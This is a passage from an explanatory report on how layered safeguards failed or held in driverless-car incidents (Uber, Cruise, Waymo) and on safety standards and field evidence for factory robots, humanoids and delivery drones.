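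The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Uber said the two systems weren't compatible at the time, Streetsblog USA reports. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the simulations are a rare estimate of what one missing layer could have done in a real crash.

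The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB also found that Uber rarely reviewed recordings of its operators.

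In an emergency, the car depended on its operator to intervene, because Uber had restricted its own software's emergency braking and disabled Volvo's. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator was therefore likely to become a weaker safeguard as the car's driving improved.

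After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during self-driving, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers already knew the details of this crash.

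### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it told NHTSA that the collision-detection software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software therefore commanded the car to pull over instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's legs stayed in view of one of the car's side cameras throughout, but the software did not track them.

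The fallback worked as designed, but it acted on a mistaken description of the crash. Pulling over is usually sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. After the car hits a person, however, dragging them is far worse than blocking a lane. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has lost track of a pedestrian it has just hit can't establish that the chance is that low.

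Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet driving a million miles would have less than a 10% chance of encountering one, so ordinary road testing was unlikely to expose the fault. Engineers could have tested for it by putting a dummy under a stationary car and checking whether the car stayed still.

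Cruise also weakened regulators' oversight. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash and played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but did not point it out. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. A regulator told only that the car hit someone and stopped would have no reason to question its fallback. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, not a plan to deceive, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

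### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood swept the car away, but no one was injured, according to The Washington Times (2026).

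The car detected the water but responded wrongly, because on faster roads its software could slow for such water without stopping. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, but it doesn't make deep water passable. The warehouse robot's check avoids this mistake by treating any floor it can't confirm is safe as blocked, and a car could treat water of unknown depth the same way.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. On the day of the incident, it had introduced weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood. This interim fix narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but, as Waymo describes it, didn't change what a car would do on reaching deep water, so it could work only if Waymo correctly predicted where water would collect. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

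About a month later, Waymo suspended service in Dallas and five other cities after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Waymo had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognize and respond to closures.

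On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Phoenix zones had been planned in advance, so better information about closures could have kept cars out of them. Such information helps less if a car misreads the cones or gives another hazard priority. Waymo's first repair seems to have addressed how cars entered the Phoenix zones without fixing the broader weakness in how they handle construction zones.

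The incidents also came in clusters, five on one day and seven on another, as one would expect from cars that share software. With a monitor that covers the whole fleet, the operator could keep the other cars away from a closed lane as soon as one car has entered it.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June to update their software. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, but in November California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after more of them entered construction zones.

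### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cause was an interaction between two parts of its software.

Waymo's software has an older feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and another that predicts what other road users intend to do. A release dated 20 August changed the prediction method, and the software then classified some cars that were waiting for a bus as being in its way. The older feature made those cars drive on. It hadn't caused this problem before, so a test of either feature alone could easily have missed it.

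Waymo identified the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

People outside the company also found cases. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus as students were getting off. In Austin, cameras mounted on school buses recorded violations (Education Week, 2026). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November.

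The Austin school district reported five more incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and the district's total had reached 23 by January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another incident on 25 March 2026. Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the safety engineer Philip Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

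On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

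It is hard to tell from this how much the fix helped, because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 40 incidents in the nine school weeks before the fix was complete and 60 afterwards:

| When the 60 later incidents happened | Incidents per school week before | Incidents per school week after | Reduction |
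|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over about 36 school weeks, to November 2026 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 62% |
| All within about 15 school weeks, by the end of March | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10% |

In both rows, most incidents came after the fix. Either way, Waymo's cars were still passing school buses illegally after the company said it had finished the fix. To measure the fix's effect, NHTSA would need the dates of the incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

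### Remote assistance as a layer

At least one incident after the fix had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not explain the agent's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

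Remote assistance lets a person elsewhere give a driverless car information or advice. It can help when the software can't interpret a scene, but in Austin the car had already stopped, and the agent's answer led it to drive on. A safer rule would let one agent make the car more cautious but require stronger evidence before the car drives past a possible school bus. Waymo could ask a second agent to confirm a "No", although two agents looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake.

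Remote staff can also prevent a bad fallback. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. After such a collision, a car should stay where it is until someone knows that moving is safe, but Cruise's taxi did not. NHTSA is still investigating whether the Waymo car was cautious enough before the collision.

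The arrangement can break down when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at them and blocked streets. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary of other news coverage. Waymo later said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. A surge in these requests during the outage delayed the answers. Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

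Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually get five. If a power cut causes 40 cars a minute to request help, the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait ten minutes for an answer. A staffing plan based on ordinary days would not account for this backlog because it assumes cars need help at different times.

Dozens of cars stopping at dark junctions can block the roads that fire engines need, even though stopping is a cautious choice for a single car. Developers therefore have to test fallbacks across a fleet as well as in one car. They should also plan for remote assistance to be slow or unavailable, for example by giving each car a way to clear the junction without it.

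School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance. A company could address some of these concerns by publishing how often its remote agents give wrong answers and how long cars wait for help.

### How the layers failed

The table compares the cases by type of failure. A dash means that the published accounts don't identify a failure of that type.

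| Case | Absent | Mistaken | Bypassed | Acted on another layer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Hard braking to soften a crash; a second operator | Classification and prediction; the operator wasn't watching | Volvo's emergency braking | Planning, which treated Herzberg as stationary |
| Cruise, 2023 | – | Collision detection | – | The fallback, which pulled over |
| Waymo, floods | A reliable stop for deep water on faster roads | – | – | – |
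| Waymo, construction zones | – | Recognition of the zone, or the priority given to other hazards | – | Planning, when the car failed to recognise the zone |
| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | – | Prediction | The car's stop for the bus | The feature that avoids blocking priority vehicles |
| Waymo, school bus on 12 January 2026 | – | The remote agent's answer | The car's stop for the bus | The car's decision to drive on |
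| Waymo, power cut | Enough remote assistance for a citywide surge | – | – | – |

In five of the seven cases, one part of the system acted on another part's error. Developers can miss these failures if they test each layer separately with correct inputs, so they also need to test each layer with the wrong inputs it might get from the rest of the stack. For the Cruise taxi, that would have meant giving the fallback a frontal impact mislabeled as a side impact and checking whether it moved the car.

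### Did Waymo contain these faults or miss them?

Waymo's defenders can argue that its monitoring worked. The company identified the first school-bus case itself and restricted driving on flood-prone roads within a day. It reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and no one was hurt in the San Antonio flood. Its overall rate of serious crashes is far below the human benchmark. A learned policy will always make some mistakes that developers didn't predict, so a stack needs a way to find and limit them after release.

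Containing a fault took longer than finding one. Eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus case and the end of the update. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week at the time, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time, although some cars got the fix earlier. Luck also limited the harm, because the car that the flood swept away was empty.

Critics can reply that Waymo should have found these faults before release. School buses, roadworks and floods are familiar hazards, and Waymo's release criteria cover traffic rules and scenarios that could badly injure someone. The company hasn't published the tests it ran on the August release, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests left out stopped school buses or included them without triggering the fault.

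A gradual release would probably not have exposed the school-bus fault quickly. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles at the fleet's usual mileage. If a small group of cars had first driven 100,000 miles with the new software, the chance of a citation would have been only 8%. Tests with a real or simulated bus would have been much more efficient. If the fault appeared in 1 of 20 encounters, 60 varied encounters would have had a 95% chance of revealing it.

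The criticism of Waymo's repairs is stronger. In all three recalls, similar incidents followed its first response:

- After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo introduced measures for freeway closures, and seven cars then entered construction lanes in the Bay Area.
- After the San Antonio flood, it restricted where its cars could drive, and two cars then stopped in floodwater in Atlanta.
- After the school-bus update, its cars continued to pass stopped buses.

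By then, Waymo knew which hazards to test. It says it validated the school-bus fix before installing it, but it hasn't published how many encounters it tested, how much it varied them or whether the tests included remote agents. The 12 January incident is a good reason to test with remote agents, since the software could pass a test on its own even if the whole system still drove past the bus.

Successful repairs attract little attention and give NHTSA no reason to open a query, so failed ones are overrepresented in the public record. These cases therefore don't prove that most of Waymo's repairs fail, and the later incidents may have had new causes. Still, Waymo appears to have been better at finding faults through monitoring than at confirming through validation that they were gone. Before restoring a service, a company should publish how many relevant encounters its repair has to handle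 and how many failures it will accept, then report on-road results against that target.

### Successful interventions go unreported

A layered system usually crashes only when every layer that could have prevented the crash has failed. If one of them works, there is often nothing to investigate, so crash investigations that find many failed safeguards are not evidence that the safeguards rarely work.

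Suppose two fleets each encounter 1,000 situations that would lead to a crash without safeguards. One fleet's safeguards prevent 990 crashes and the other's prevent 500. Investigators would have 10 crashes to study from the first fleet and 500 from the second, and the individual reports could look very similar. To compare the fleets' safeguards, investigators would need to know how many dangerous situations each fleet faced, including those that ended safely.

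Waymo's school-bus report states that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional as they passed the buses. If a child had stepped out and a car had braked in time, that ability would have compensated for the mistake of passing the bus. The report doesn't give a count of such events, so we can't tell whether this layer prevented any collisions or never had to act.

After a crash, an investigator can usually find a missing safeguard, but may not know how often cars drove safely without it. In Tempe, the operator looked away for long periods throughout the roughly 19 minutes of the trip before the crash. Uber's other cars may have completed many trips with equally distracted operators, and investigators would need to know about those trips to estimate how much distraction increased the risk.

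Investigators can learn more about a layer's effect by rerunning the same event with and without it, as Volvo did in simulations of its emergency braking. Developers could do the same with near misses and with the warehouse robot's blocked commands.

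## Field evidence from factory robots, humanoids and drones

Investigators can trace the failures of driverless cars partly because US companies have to report crashes to federal regulators. The public record for robots is much thinner, and most of it concerns machines whose safety doesn't depend on AI. For example, a fence around a robot arm works equally well whether a learned policy or a fixed program controls it.

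### Safeguards that don't rely on the robot's AI

Factories protect people from robots in four main ways:

- **Fences** keep people out of the robot's working area, and opening the gate stops the robot.
- **Safety-rated stops** hold the robot still while someone is in its area, and a separate circuit checks that it hasn't moved.
- **Force limits** let the robot touch a person, but not hard enough to cause injury.
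- **Speed and separation monitoring** slows the robot as people approach and stops it if they come too close.

A laser scanner can trigger a stop without identifying what it has detected, so the robot will stop even if the learned policy is wrong about its surroundings. Littlewood and Rushby describe this kind of simple second channel. Force limits are less general, because a gentle push is still dangerous if the robot is holding a knife.

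Speed and separation monitoring extends the warehouse robot's stopping-distance check to people who are moving:

minimum separation = distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops + distance the robot covers while reacting + robot's braking distance + allowance for outstretched arms and measurement error

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, proposes limits for Amazon's warehouse robots, which have a top speed of 2.0 m/s in his example. They would slow to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m. Suppose a robot at top speed reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 4 m/s², while someone walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. With an allowance of 0.2 m, the minimum separation is

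0.96 m + 0.20 m + 0.50 m + 0.20 m = 1.86 m

The braking rate and the allowance are invented, but with these numbers the 2 m limit leaves 14 cm to spare. Negri also describes a scenario where 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and latency rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no component has failed. If the robot took 180 milliseconds to react, it would need 2.15 m, which is more than the 2 m limit. Engineers therefore have to measure reaction times with the whole fleet running, not just one robot.

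### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including tools, workpieces and the surrounding cell. The 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The 2025 edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for collaborative robots.

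Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports other changes, including two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements, test methods for each class and rules on cybersecurity. The standard has also dropped the term "collaborative robot". IDEC, which makes industrial controls, explains that the standard now refers to collaborative applications, in which the robot and a person share a safeguarded space for at least part of the work. The change is sensible because an arm that is safe when moving foam blocks may be dangerous when moving sheet metal.

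Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard have been legally presumed to meet the EU Machinery Directive requirements it covers, according to IBF Solutions.

Certification shows that a product meets the standard, but it doesn't measure how many injuries the product prevents. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 m/s without a fence and slows when it detects something nearby, had been certified to Part 1. A factory that installs the arm still has to assess its own application under Part 2. The announcement gives no results from factories.

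Part 2 also excludes two things that matter for newer robots: hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms, and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A warehouse robot's driving falls under a separate standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4. According to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that have to balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. A humanoid walking through a factory therefore had no safety standard written for it.

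### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

Cutting the power is a good fallback for most robot arms because their brakes hold them in place, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average weight of a humanoid as 66 kg. If one loses power, it could fall and trap a child or an elderly person underneath.

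Some humanoids are much heavier. Digit 5, which Agility Robotics introduced in September 2026, is 1.8 m tall and weighs 128.8 kg, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 m in a fall, it would release about 1,010 joules. When walking at 1 m/s, it has only 64 joules of kinetic energy, so an emergency stop that made it fall could be far more dangerous than letting it keep walking. The falling robot could hit anyone within about 1.8 m, even though its feet had stopped.

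An earlier version of Digit handles this with a "category 1" stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. This works when someone presses the emergency button on a working robot, but not when the battery fails or a knee motor stops responding, because the stop depends on those parts.

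Other manufacturers have tried to make falls less dangerous or prevent them entirely. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes a robot from the German company Neura that first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts its robot on a heavy wheeled base instead.

As a third option, Digit 5 can sit down when a person comes close. Unlike standing, sitting is a safe final state of the kind a Simplex backup needs. But if sitting down took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m before the robot finished. In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Someone who appears 1.5 m away could reach the robot in less than a second.

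ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the committee was still reviewing a draft in September 2026 and that ISO's member countries must then vote on it. Publication is due around May 2028.

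The draft of Part 1 covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access (ISO), so even when finished it won't apply to a humanoid in someone's home. ISO plans a separate second part on integrating the robots into applications (ISO).

### NVIDIA Halos and Digit 5

The chip company NVIDIA sells a safety system called Halos for Robotics, and Agility is using parts of it in Digit's human detection. NVIDIA says the robot's computer contains a "safety island" with its own power, clock and connections, so a fault in the main AI processor shouldn't disable it. The operating system can also keep safety programs separate from the AI software.

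Halos also includes a design for cameras mounted around the building, which could help with blind corners. It works in four steps:

1. An AI model processes the camera images and tracks people and vehicles.
2. A runtime monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions, such as dim lighting.
3. Another program combines reports from several cameras, discards any that arrive too late and passes on those that reach a high confidence threshold.
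4. A simple program on the safety island stops the robot, changes its speed, or switches its onboard safeguards off and on.

The high threshold in the third step could discard an uncertain sighting of a person. A cautious designer would have the robot slow down when a report is late or uncertain, and NVIDIA says customers can change this logic.

The fourth step lets one layer switch off another. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift has to load a trailer, but its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system temporarily disables the forklift's onboard safeguards. It restores them if someone enters the area or the monitor finds a problem with the images.

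Suppose the cameras and the onboard sensors each independently miss 1 person in 1,000. With both active, they miss 1 in a million, but with the onboard sensors off, the miss rate is 1 in 1,000. That may be acceptable if people rarely enter the area, but the safety case should use the higher figure for the time when the sensors are off. NVIDIA claims that the arrangement is faster and more reliable than onboard sensors alone, but gives no measurements.

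Agility's Digit 5 robot has its own sensors, which the company's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, described to journalists only as a few different types of vision-based sensor. When the robot detects someone, it can move away, stand still or sit. NVIDIA doesn't say that Agility uses the building cameras.

Agility's chief executive told McKinsey, in *Meet your robotic coworker*, that the company had solved the problem of working safely near people. Velagapudi said more cautiously that Agility was still building its safety file. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is reviewing Digit before an outside agency decides on certification. The laboratory is accredited, but it inspects products built on NVIDIA's components, so the outside review matters more.

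There appear to be no independent results for Halos and Digit together. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the forklift concept, but this was a design review. Neither NVIDIA nor Agility has published how often the human-detection system misses someone, how often it stops the robot unnecessarily, or whether it has reduced injuries.

A safety rating for the computer doesn't settle these questions, because these ratings mainly cover faults such as a processor error or a lost message, not a working vision model's failure to recognise people. Under Negri's proposal, for example, the warehouse robots' perception software would have to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, so it could miss 1,000 of them and still pass.

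### Injury counts without operating hours

The best injury figures come from American workplace records. In a 2023 study in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, about 1.6 a year. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen (2024) reviewed severe injuries that employers had reported to OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, and found 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile robots.

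Neither study had data on how many hours people spent near robots, so neither could calculate an injury rate. Mobile robots were involved in fewer accidents, but they could still be more dangerous per hour if far fewer were in use. The records also can't show how safe learned policies are, because most industrial robots in those years ran fixed programs.

Accounts of individual deaths show how protection can fail. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes deaths in 1979, 1981 and 1984, two of them after someone had bypassed a fence or an interlock. This suggests that the barriers were needed, but three cases are too few to estimate how many deaths barriers prevent. Designers should also ask why people bypass barriers, since needless stops are one likely reason.

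Evidence on injuries from humanoids comes mostly from manufacturers. They told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint republished in July 2026, that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. The same report mentions one that kicked a small child during a performance in China. That incident became known through a viral video, and less dramatic ones could easily go unnoticed.

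Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in North American warehouses and factories. Even if nobody was seriously injured, the rule of three would show only that the rate is below one serious injury per 21,700 hours. The safety controller in Agility's Digit robot meets "performance level d", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate from operation alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about four years for 100 robots working 20 hours a day.

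The 65,000 hours also provide little evidence about how Digit behaves around people. At one auto-parts factory, the robots work inside a plexiglass cage. If someone was within reach for 1% of that time, only 650 hours would be relevant, and an absence of serious injuries in those hours would rule out only rates above one per 217 hours. Digit 5 is meant to work without a cage, but Agility doesn't plan to give customers early access until the first half of 2027.

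Amazon's planned trials would produce more useful data. Negri describes a 30-day pilot of a new runtime monitor and speed controller on 10 warehouse robots, followed by a six-month trial on 120. If the robots ran day and night, the larger trial would give about 526,000 robot-hours, too few to measure rare injuries but enough to count late stops, missed people and unnecessary slowdowns. As of March 2026, Amazon had not scheduled either trial.

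The need for such data is growing quickly. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 over the full year, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.

### Delivery drones

Drones have the same fallback problem as humanoids, because cutting a drone's motors is safe only on the ground. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon. Bloomberg reported in 2025, citing NTSB records, that rain had caused false lidar readings, which led the software to register the drones as landed and shut off their motors.

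A software update had reportedly made the lidar more sensitive to rain. Amazon's previous model had switches on its underside that detected contact with the ground, but the company had left them off the MK30. Amazon disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes.

If Bloomberg's account is right, two changes that might each have been tolerable combined to cause the crashes. Rain can confuse a lidar but is unlikely to press a mechanical switch, so the switch could have provided an independent check. The case also suggests that before removing a backup sensor, developers should test what happens when the remaining sensors are wrong, and repeat that test whenever the software that reads those sensors changes. However, the error seems to have been in deciding whether the drone had landed, so the crashes aren't evidence about learned policies.

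Zipline, which began by delivering blood in Rwanda, has the most extensive record. By its own count, its drones have flown more than 100 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. The rule of three would put the rate below 0.03 serious injuries per million miles. The record is impressive, but much of the flying was over thinly populated areas, where a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone. A better measure would count crashes and emergency landings as well as injuries, and adjust for how many people live under the route.

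### How the evidence compares with that for driverless cars

| | Incident reports | Exposure | Independent analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Companies must report crashes to NHTSA | Waymo publishes its mileage, but most companies don't | IIHS has recounted Waymo's crashes, and the NTSB investigates some cases |
| Factory robots | US employers report deaths and severe injuries | No hours near people | Peer-reviewed counts, but no rates |
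| Humanoids | Workplace rules apply, but there is no dedicated public register | Agility's total hours, mostly without details of how close people were | No published injury rates |
| Delivery drones | Authorities investigate some crashes | Company totals, such as Zipline's | Investigations of single crashes, but no comparison like the IIHS study |

Waymo's record allows a comparison between a complete stack and human drivers. The field evidence for robots with learned policies doesn't yet allow a similar comparison, because there is no established human benchmark for moving boxes in a shared aisle, and few robots have worked around people without a barrier for long enough to establish a failure rate.

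The case for layered safeguards on these robots therefore rests on engineering arguments and on laboratory tests, in which collisions remained common even with a filter. The case is strongest for fences and safety-rated stops because they don't depend on the policy. A company that replaces a fence with AI-based human detection needs to show how often the new system misses people, including those who are crouching, carrying large boxes or partly hidden, because the fence's record doesn't apply to the new system.

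Manufacturers could start collecting this evidence before they remove the fences. They could run human detection on fenced robots and check its results against a separate sensor that records everyone who walks past. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied encounters without a miss would put the miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A busy factory could record that many in a few weeks, without anyone having to stand next to the robot.
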